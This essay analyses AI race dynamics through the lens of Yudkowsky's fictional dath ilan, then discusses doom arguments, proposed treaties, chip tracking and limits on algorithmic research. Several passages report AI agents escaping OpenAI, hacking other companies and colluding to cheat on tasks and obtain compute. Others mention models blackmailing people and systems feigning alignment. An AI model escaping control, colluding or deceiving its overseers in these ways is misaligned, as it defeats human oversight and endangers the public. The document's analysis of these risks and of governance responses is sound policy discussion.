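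But Alexander also asks why life isn't already as bad as this process could make it. His answers are spare resources, physical limits, the need for companies and politicians to please people to succeed, and coordination. He considers only coordination a good reason, by which he means agreements with some way to enforce them.

Other readers of the session argued that if the average citizen understood economics, confirmation bias and the prisoner's dilemma, most of these traps would disappear or never form. The FDA couldn't convince such people that slow approvals protect them, and local officials couldn't win support for housing rules that make housing scarcer.

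This reply is stronger than it first appears, because a regulator's incentives depend partly on what the public understands. Officials will be slow if voters blame them for approving a harmful drug but not for delaying a useful one, and careful officials will speed up if voters count the deaths from both mistakes. The original objection assumes that people could become much wiser without changing the incentives they create for one another.

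The reply works less well for two rival countries, which have no voters in common. Both governments can understand the prisoner's dilemma perfectly and still race. Their understanding helps only if they use it to change the payoffs, for example through inspections or a shared prize.

Kindness could change the payoffs too. *slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply to the essay, suggests that Alexander is much too pessimistic because he treats people as 100 percent selfish, and that assuming 95 percent would change the outcome. In the race, this could mean that each developer values its rival's payoff at 5 percent of its own. That is enough to make mutual restraint stable only if the race is already close to a stag hunt. When C is 1, it would take about 16 percent. When C is 1.5, just below the point where the race becomes a stag hunt anyway, 2 or 3 percent is enough.

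### Where dath ilan's advantage comes from

Yudkowsky gives dath ilan smarter people than Earth's, schools that teach everyone to coordinate, and a carefully designed government. The stories present these advantages together, but each would have a different effect in a race to build AGI.

Intelligence helps people follow an argument, but it doesn't necessarily help them decide whom to trust. In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, one of Yudkowsky's characters, an economist, observes that the average politician is smarter than the average voter, so voters hear plausible arguments for everything and learn to discount them all. Making everyone smarter by the same amount would leave that gap in place. The gap is wide in dath ilan, where the Keepers reason far better than ordinary citizens. Greater intelligence also did little to help the Representatives judge the Keeper's plan for AGI, because she didn't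 give them her reasons.

Training makes a bigger difference, because dath ilani have all learned the same decision theory and know that everyone else has too. In a stag hunt, each player therefore has good reason to expect restraint from the other. It is also more plausible that two strangers will reason alike. Neither advantage requires exceptional intelligence, although Yudkowsky presumably thinks the lessons would be harder to teach on Earth.

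Institutions probably matter most. Some evidence for this is that people of ordinary intelligence on Earth get very different results under different rules. European regulators had approved the fish-oil product while American hospitals still struggled to get it. Anaesthetists in the United States tolerated roughly the same death rate for more than two decades, then adopted common monitoring standards in the 1980s, partly because patients kept suing them. The death rate eventually fell about a hundredfold. European governments are worse than America's in other ways, as another of Yudkowsky's characters, who often thinks people are simply stupid, objects, but that also suggests that rules make a difference.

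*Inadequate Equilibria* includes a visitor from a better-run planet much like dath ilan, with prediction markets and trusted leaders called Serious People. When a scientist there reports an important finding, two others test it without communicating with each other, and the funders of all three share the public honour. In medicine, some specialists predict how patients will do, others plan their treatment, and outsiders score the results. Each arrangement rewards work that Earth's system doesn't. People on the visitor's planet can also promise to act if enough others promise the same, which lets them leave a bad equilibrium together.

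For AGI, dath ilan's most important institution is its single world government. No rival country can get ahead, and the researchers all work on the same secret project, so none of them gains by finishing first. In the race model, a team that values another team's safe success as much as its own never benefits from racing, however small the danger. Ordinary people with one government and one project would have much of this advantage too, as long as they could stop anyone from starting a second project.

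The secrecy makes dath ilan depend even more on its institutions. A dath ilani chip designer has never heard of AGI, so they can't weigh its dangers. In the race game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless developers earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each, ignoring the risk of disaster. Caution yields more overall only when the maximum risk is above about 13 percent. To a designer who doesn't know about the risk, faster chips look good for everyone, and even with training in coordination they would see no reason to hold back. The Keepers therefore need controls that work on people who don't know why the controls exist.

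Yudkowsky says much less about how dath ilan got such good institutions. The visitor admits that coordinated action requires an institution that most people trust and know that others trust. A society without one can't easily coordinate to create it. The economist in the book suggests that Singapore, perhaps the best-governed country on Earth, succeeded because Lee Kuan Yew gained great personal power and "happened to know some economics", while hundreds of similar experiments ended horribly. Dath ilan's cleverer and better-trained population might have improved its odds, or dath ilan might also have been lucky. The characters can't tell, because the Great Screen hides the founding of their government along with the rest of their history.

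## Dath ilan as a foil for the real response to AI

Whatever gave dath ilan its institutions, Earth doesn't have them, and some people see that contrast as a reason to expect disaster. Their argument has four steps:

1. A competent civilization that discovered AGI would stop, put much of its talent on the problem, and proceed only under strict security.
2. Earth isn't doing this.
3. So Earth's response is inadequate.
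4. So people should expect it to fail.

Yudkowsky takes all four steps in essays about the real world, though he usually compares Earth with unnamed "surviving worlds" rather than with dath ilan. The last step needs the most support, because a response could be much worse than dath ilan's and still be good enough.

### The steps in Yudkowsky's essays

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released his reply five years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). It lists six requirements, with several levels of performance for each. At the time, he thought no project on Earth was worth joining. Dath ilan's project, as far as the stories describe it, compares with his standards like this:

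| Requirement | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate | Dath ilan's project |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The whole governing board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | The highest Keeper and all nine Legislators back the plan |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know | Even the 324 Representatives don't hear the reasons |
| Operational security | No major government can easily steal the code unnoticed, and guards watch computers that have no outside connection | Maximum security, plus surveillance of the whole society |
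| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own good ideas | The Keepers take oaths and act as a counterweight to Governance |
| Alignment mindset | Someone who can invent new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited authority | Schools teach everyone the basic problems without mentioning AI |
| Resources | A two-year lead over all competitors | A fifth of the world's smart people and no competitors |

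For resources, Yudkowsky adds a level above "excellent" called "unrealistic". At this level, a single worldwide project has vastly more computing power and researchers than anyone else and can spend an extra ten years or more on alignment. He says this is how "our distant, surviving cousins" are doing it, in parallel histories that split from ours centuries ago and became more competent. The description matches dath ilan, though he doesn't name it. He uses this ideal to measure how far Earth falls short, but tells readers not to attempt it here because he thinks nobody could put such a project under trustworthy leaders, and it would become a more dangerous competitor.

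The strict security follows from Yudkowsky's guess about the last stage of the work. He expects the leading project to spend at least a year with a machine that its makers can't yet use safely to stop other projects, but that anyone could make lethal by removing its safeguards. A thief with the code could destroy the world almost immediately, and one with only the key ideas could build an unsafe version with perhaps a tenth of the labour, since most of the work goes into safety. He points out that a secretive project that merges with an open one becomes a secretive department of an open organization, so cooperation between projects doesn't help much if one of them is careless.

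Yudkowsky applies the comparison to the whole field in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In surviving worlds, he writes, work on the problem started earlier, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead, and the key people look for flaws in their own plans without waiting for a critic to find them. He complains that on Earth the job of pointing out lethal problems still falls to "one tired guy with health problems".

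He also explains that Earth can't just decide against building AGI because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big developers hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stop worldwide. Dath ilan uses its controls to try to stop both.

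Two months earlier, in a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", Yudkowsky had already advised readers to stop expecting survival and to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant continuing to make a real effort. He published it on April Fools' Day, but a colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and the closing exchange were jokes. In it, he imagines a researcher who finds signs that a system in training may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. The evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind, so they carry on. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

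*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, gives a technical reason for the first step. While a machine is too weak to kill everyone, engineers can test their ideas on it and correct mistakes. Once it is strong enough to do so, their ideas must already work, because nobody would survive a failure. A civilization that understood this would want to solve alignment, however long that took, before building a machine that strong.

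Dath ilan hides both the danger of AGI and the plan for surviving it from nearly everyone, unlike the surviving worlds Yudkowsky describes elsewhere. In *AGI Ruin*, those worlds have a written plan that is "not secret". In "Death With Dignity", he expects that if anyone survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger. He also rejects lying to keep the public calm, because nobody would have a reason to believe the liars later, when everyone needed to cooperate. These views may be compatible with dath ilan's secrecy, since Earth's public has already heard of AGI and dath ilan's hasn't. But a critic who holds up dath ilan as an example for Earth still has to explain whether Earth should copy the secrecy.

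### Who compares Earth with dath ilan

Many complaints about Earth's response to AI don't depend on dath ilan. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, boasting that the company's new search engine would make Google "dance". Yudkowsky writes that a chief executive would not talk this way "in a sane world", and that people needed to take the problem seriously thirty years ago.

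*Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* uses a standard that people on Earth already meet. Its author is a physicist who spent six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built things that had to work the first time they mattered, such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He thinks the comparison reflects badly on OpenAI and every other group racing to build AGI. This criticism is more persuasive than an appeal to fiction because nobody can reply that humans are incapable of such care.

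People who do name dath ilan are more often trying to work something out than to condemn Earth. One reader of the passages Kwa collected found dath ilan useful for thinking about how to improve the odds of solving alignment. In another discussion, a reader imagined every possible history from the discovery of fire to the point where someone is about to build superintelligence, and asked whether one, a hundred, or a million would look like Earth for each one that looked like dath ilan.

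Someone answered that dath ilans were probably much rarer. Coordination like theirs seems to need a population with a lot of mathematical training, which probably wouldn't appear long before AI does, so a civilization would have little time to learn to coordinate that well. They gave the opposite view roughly a 10 percent chance, mostly because some early accident might have made Earth unusual.

If civilizations as competent as dath ilan are rare, Earth's response to AI is normal, but it could still be inadequate. It was also normal for a medieval town to respond to the plague with religious processions, which didn't stop it. The rarity of such civilizations is more relevant to how much blame Earth deserves than to predicting whether its response will work.

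The dath ilan stories are also no evidence for the first premise. Yudkowsky had the planet's leaders stop because he already believed stopping was wise. A novelist who thought alignment was easy could invent an equally competent planet whose people built AGI in ten years and were glad they did.

### Whether a competent civilization would have to stop

The case for stopping rests on the claims that alignment is very hard and that it has to work the first time. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, but he considers it lethal to have a deadline and only one try. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. With a century and unlimited retries, they could work out the textbook's contents themselves.

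Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, dispute both claims in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book compares AI training to evolution, which selected people for having children, yet they ended up with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. The book argues that, likewise, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power.

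The reviewers reply that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so training is more like a person's upbringing. If you raise someone in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can be fairly sure they will think so too. The reviewers also find all the book's examples of real misbehaviour, such as models that blackmailed people or praised Hitler, recognizably human.

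This is a good objection to the analogy with evolution, but it is less reassuring about safety. As one commenter on the review pointed out, people also want different things from one another, and a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be a disaster too. The first premise holds if an AI's goals are bad enough for everyone else, even if they aren't alien.

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers will get more than a single try, because there is a long range between an AI that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. Microsoft is in that range today, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't conquer the planet. AI systems will pass through the same range, and developers will be able to find and fix problems on the way. They think this is already happening, because from GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI released each new model after people had used the previous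 one and found its faults.

Other writers disagree about how sudden the change will be. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a sharp jump in ability at AGI and lists Yudkowsky and Soares among those who expect only one chance. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts uneven but continuous improvement, with no single "AGI moment" that anyone would recognize at the time.

Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that would succeed if it tried to take over, and its makers may not know they have reached it. So it matters how much they can learn from the weaker systems before it. Yudkowsky worries that the most dangerous faults appear late, including pretending to be aligned. If that fault appears at about the average time, roughly half of the others will appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they observe.

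In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn little from experiments and failures before then. He expected ordinary research methods to work fairly well. He thought the lack of a forced test mostly makes things harder for institutions, because a developer can push ahead without having solved the problem.

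The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July, agents were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Groups of them cooperated to cheat on tasks and obtain computing resources. Everyone survived and investigators could study what had happened, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But warnings are useful only if developers stop long enough to act on them, and the trouble went on for months. New groups of agents formed after OpenAI had wiped out earlier ones, and the company gave only a partial account at the end of July.

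Even an optimist could still accept a weaker version of the first premise, that a competent civilization would advance slowly enough to learn from each system before building the next. Such a civilization would need a way to restrain its fastest developers, but it might not need to hide the whole subject or halt for generations. Secrecy could even slow its learning. Many faults in language models were discovered because millions of people used them, and a hidden laboratory has far fewer users. Opponents of a pause similarly argue that researchers can't test safety methods on stronger models if nobody builds any.

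### From inadequate to doomed

Even if Earth's response is inadequate, it could still succeed. In "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky proposes a scale on which every improvement counts, measuring "dignity" in humanity's log odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction) earns one point.

Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, which makes the odds 1 to 999. Doubling the odds once raises the chance to about 0.2 percent, which hardly seems worth the effort. Ten doublings raise it to 51 percent, and the eleventh adds another 17 percentage points. After fifteen, the chance is 97 percent, the figure Yudkowsky gives dath ilan.

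This scale has no cutoff between an adequate response and a futile one. A partial response might produce four or five doublings, and a late one might produce two. The fourth step therefore depends on how many doublings Earth can still achieve, which nobody can learn by comparing Earth with dath ilan. Yudkowsky expects people to achieve a few and then be set back by bad surprises, because surprises in a difficult new field usually make things harder. His forecast is about AI research, and someone who finds Christiano more convincing will make a different one.

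The link between competence and survival is also weaker than the argument suggests. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects many of the better worlds to die anyway. He adds that having a single critical try would be an enormous threat to humanity even with unlimited time. Dath ilan has unlimited time and only one critical try, yet he puts its chance of success at 97 percent. He may think dath ilan is far more capable than those better worlds, but then most of its advantage must come from qualities the essays don't describe.

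In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), someone asked Yudkowsky whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He said the reasons were technical, and that everybody would die even if the social situation were vastly better. He argued that a few cooperating projects, or a few governments unwilling to start nuclear wars, couldn't stop someone else from building AGI up to two years later. But stopping others from building AGI is largely a social problem, and a world government like dath ilan's would solve much of it.

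Some readers accepted his pessimism but disliked the advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumes that doom is very likely and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but describes the talk of dying as demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a player who needs one should play as though it is coming, even if it probably isn't.

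MIRI has since adopted a goal that makes sense only if a late response could work. In its 2024 communications strategy, it set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, states that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

Jurkovic (2026) defends a still later response in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, which suggests that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 without a slowdown. If the leading company hasn't solved alignment by the time AI is rapidly improving itself, survival may depend on a pause or sharp slowdown that begins within six to twelve months. Jurkovic would seek one from the laboratories or the state of California, and considers the federal government a realistic target only after an incident about ten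 times worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

This requires restraint from developers who are already close to finishing, when the temptation to rush is strongest, but it doesn't require a civilization like dath ilan. Dath ilan's leaders acted while the technology was still generations away and had to ask people to give up far less.

### The two responses in late 2026

Dath ilan's plan calls for a fifth of the world's smart people, a far larger share than works on AI safety on Earth. In November 2026 Jurkovic was still urging people to persuade the laboratories to devote more of their computing power to safety research. Earth may have a source of labour that dath ilan lacks, which is AI systems that can do research. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts that they will make safety researchers significantly more productive. But AI also speeds up the work that makes safety urgent, and the researchers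 would be relying on the kind of system they don't yet know how to trust.

Security is further from the fictional plan. In Yudkowsky's adequate project, AGI code runs in a guarded room with no connection to the outside, while the agents at OpenAI reached the internet. Anthropic has been more careful with some of its releases. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected companies at first, so they could prepare defences against the model's hacking ability. That protects the public from a finished model, but it doesn't stop rivals from building their own.

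Dath ilan needs no international agreement, because it has no separate countries. On Earth, a worldwide halt would require rival states to accept a treaty like those some campaigners have drafted. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, observe that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which makes such a treaty harder to reach.

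The same statement is Earth's closest counterpart to the Keeper's speech. Altman and Brockman ask the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their promise that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

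Altman and Brockman's limits are stricter in one respect than dath ilan's plan, which presumably allows AGI once someone has solved alignment. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so their limits would still apply after someone had solved alignment.

But the Keeper asked for halts, and OpenAI is still building AI. In the same statement, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to continue making smarter AI, and they praise competition for driving progress and preventing any one group from gaining too much power. Dath ilan's leaders instead chose a single project with no competitors. Dispatches also reports that in June Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause. Offers like these could help if the race is a stag hunt, but they would help much less if nobody can check who has stopped.

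The laboratories would also have to agree on what to measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the laboratories would agree not to go below some number. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but if two models have the same score, one can still be much more dangerous than the other, depending on their later training and the tools people connect them to.

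The biggest difference between dath ilan and Earth is that people in dath ilan stop working on AI once they believe it is dangerous, while many of the people on Earth who believe this are doing the work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, pairs that estimate with one from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of building something that could kill everyone on Earth.

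People who stay can argue that someone less careful would replace them, and in the race described earlier that may be true. But staying makes their warnings harder to believe. Dath ilan's Representatives trusted the Keeper partly because she had nothing to gain from frightening them. On Earth, the public often hears about the danger from companies that sell AI, and Wennerberg finds that few people outside a small community take it very seriously. The technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

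## Whether a coordinated society could suppress AGI research indefinitely

If the public took the warnings seriously and governments agreed to stop building more capable AI, governments would still have to decide how long to stop. They could try to delay AGI by a few decades, delay it until somebody solves alignment, or prohibit it permanently. All three plans start with the same controls, but they differ greatly in how reliable those controls must be.

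If a ban on AGI research has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent. For a ban to last forever, the enforcers would have to keep reducing that risk, because any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes failure nearly certain eventually.

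Dath ilan seems to be waiting for a solution to alignment, so its ban on AGI research has to last until one is found. If researchers have a chance *s* of solving alignment in a given year, and the ban has a chance *p* of failing, the solution comes first with a probability of about *s*/(*s* + *p*). To reach 97 percent, the figure Yudkowsky gives dath ilan, *s* has to be about 32 times *p*. If the Keepers expected the research to take around a century, they would need a ban that fails about once in 3,200 years.

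These calculations treat the yearly risk as constant. The actual risk would depend on how easily people could build AGI in secret, which would change as computers and algorithms improved.

### Controlling the chips

Any ban needs inspectors who can find violations, governments willing to punish violators, and new generations that keep agreeing to both. Violations are easiest to find when they require something conspicuous, as AI development currently does. Developers train the most capable models by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to adjust a network's internal settings. A building full of hot chips is harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick.

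Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty with a goal much like dath ilan's in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The researchers think that could take decades, so the treaty has no expiry date. Before lifting it, governments might want to see alignment researchers solve related problems for years and broadly agree on which methods work.

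The controls start in the chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few producers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the building where its owner installs it. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

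Countries would also have to register the chips they already have. Within 120 days, they would move every large cluster into facilities that inspectors can visit. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would need approval to move them. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction.

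A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The treaty would also cap training itself. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues propose these limits:

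| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| The smallest training runs | Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips outside a monitored facility | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Prohibited |

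Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small experiments, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

In 2025, between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the main cap. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a cap. The other three caps are all higher than MIRI's. One is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's.

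Inspectors would then check what the registered chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the owner's work to see whether it matches what the owner declared. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while people kept using existing AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of the data passing between a cluster and the outside world. If no method gave enough confidence, owners would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off.

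A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes. Such enforcement would have serious political consequences, but without it the most reckless country could ignore the rest of the treaty.

### Finding the chips that people hide

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips, preventing the misuse of registered ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites are harder to find.

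A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

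Sales records can help investigators trace who owns advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A small part of that million would be enough to violate the treaty. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. The largest training runs by 2025 had probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a site at the edge of what satellites can reliably find could train a model on that scale. A single container of chips could exceed MIRI's cap threefold. A government that worked hard to hide a site might conceal even 100,000 H100s, though Koopmanschap and Barten think that would be difficult.

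On Earth, the governments responsible for finding hidden chips are also best able to hide them. Dath ilan's government would have a much easier search, because it only has to find private violators, who can't rely on the police, the electricity company or the army to cover for them.

Scher and colleagues try to address this by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations, offering asylum to whistleblowers, and allowing up to 20 surprise inspections per country each year. But every surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The veto might be necessary to get both countries to sign, and using it would look suspicious, but it weakens the treaty where the two have most reason to distrust each other.

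### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap on training compute can keep AI below a certain level only while reaching that level takes more compute than the cap allows. Better algorithms or training data can reduce the amount needed.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve 15 times in ten years, falling by a factor of about 33,000. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ operations today, in ten years it would need about 3 × 10²², which 16 unregistered H100s could perform in three weeks.

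Because the halvings compound, a small error in the rate makes a big difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same estimate more exactly as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that interval implies a reduction by a factor of between about 340 and about 110 million.

Ho has since concluded that progress is much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is that the requirement falls tenfold each year, or halves about every 3.6 months. Unlike the older figure, this includes later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and admits that his best guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*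 (2025) gives a higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold, for models from 2023 to 2025, and predicts about 20-fold for the following year.

At the other extreme, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of only 1.6 a year if the training data and the size of the model stay the same. The table shows what these rates would do to a run of 10²⁷ operations:

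| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Factor after ten years | Time on 16 H100s after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone | 1.6 | 18 months | 110 | 18 years |
| Low end of Ho's new range | 2 | 12 months | 1,000 | 2 years |
| Ho's older estimate | 2.8 | 8 months | 33,000 | 3 weeks |
| Ho's new best guess | 10 | 3.6 months | 10 billion | 6 seconds |

The six-second training time in the last row is unrealistic, and mostly suggests that the recent pace can't continue for ten years. But at a factor of ten a year, the run would fit under MIRI's cap after only three years, and 16 H100s could do it in a week after five. At the older rate, these steps would take about seven and eleven years.

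A large part of the efficiency gains seems to come from better data, including text produced by stronger models. In an early example, researchers trained a small language model called DistilBERT to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities using about 3 percent of the original computing. A developer working under a computing cap could do this only if a stronger model already existed.

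Another part seems to come from the growth of computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older kind of network in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who increased their training runs therefore got more out of an invention they already had, and this looked like a stream of new inventions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that researchers needed large amounts of computing to develop and test the most important past advances.

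If so, a cap on training would also slow the research that undermines it. All the rates in the table come from a period when the largest training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year, and progress would probably be slower if the runs stopped growing. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiments on the transformer stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers had to extrapolate to 10²³.

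The effect should be stronger in dath ilan, where the public has no powerful models to imitate and no large computing clusters for experiments. On Earth, thousands of people have already downloaded strong models they could use to train smaller ones.

Hardware improvements also make a cap less effective. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If that continued, 16 H100s' worth of computing would cost less than $9,000 in ten years, and far more people could afford to break the rules. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research into faster and more efficient AI chips.

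Dath ilan appears to have done something similar, since its computing technology stalled. If the amount of computing a given sum buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, freezing hardware 20 years earlier makes that sum buy about 3,300 times less. But algorithms improving at Ho's older rate would make up for that in less than eight years, so to suppress AGI for generations, the Keepers also have to stop people from working on the algorithms.

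### Banning research and publication

On Earth, a long ban would need restrictions on research for the same reason. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, argues that governments would probably need some if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. (He isn't the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing developers needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the older rate. Enforcers might get no warning of the next such invention. Someone might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips, and then tracking chips would achieve very little.

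Their treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the coalition prohibited outright. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Developers could use only techniques from an approved list for larger training runs, so if an inspector found an unfamiliar technique, it would be evidence of illegal research.

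A reader of Yudkowsky's 2021 question-and-answer session doubted that dath ilan could enforce its norm against pornography while people still had paper. A ban on AI algorithm research has a similar weakness, since people can work out ideas on paper. They would still need computers to test them, though, and if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, limits on chips would help enforce the ban.

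The number of people to watch depends on who is included. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Inspectors could interview the few thousand at the leading companies and keep track of where they work. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including several for detecting secret projects.

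Suppressing research also has some legal precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The US government also treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. That restriction is a less encouraging precedent, because programmers abroad wrote their own encryption software.

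AI that can do research would make suppression much harder. Governments could interview every human expert and still miss an AI inventing better algorithms in a basement. Peter Barnett points out that a model trained on 100,000 chips may run on just a few, and that the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted.

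In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought it was safe to let people keep using existing models. That view is harder to defend after 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and groups of them kept re-forming. If today's models can already do serious harm or speed up AI research, governments would have to monitor their use as well as the training of new ones, which would extend the controls to far smaller clusters.

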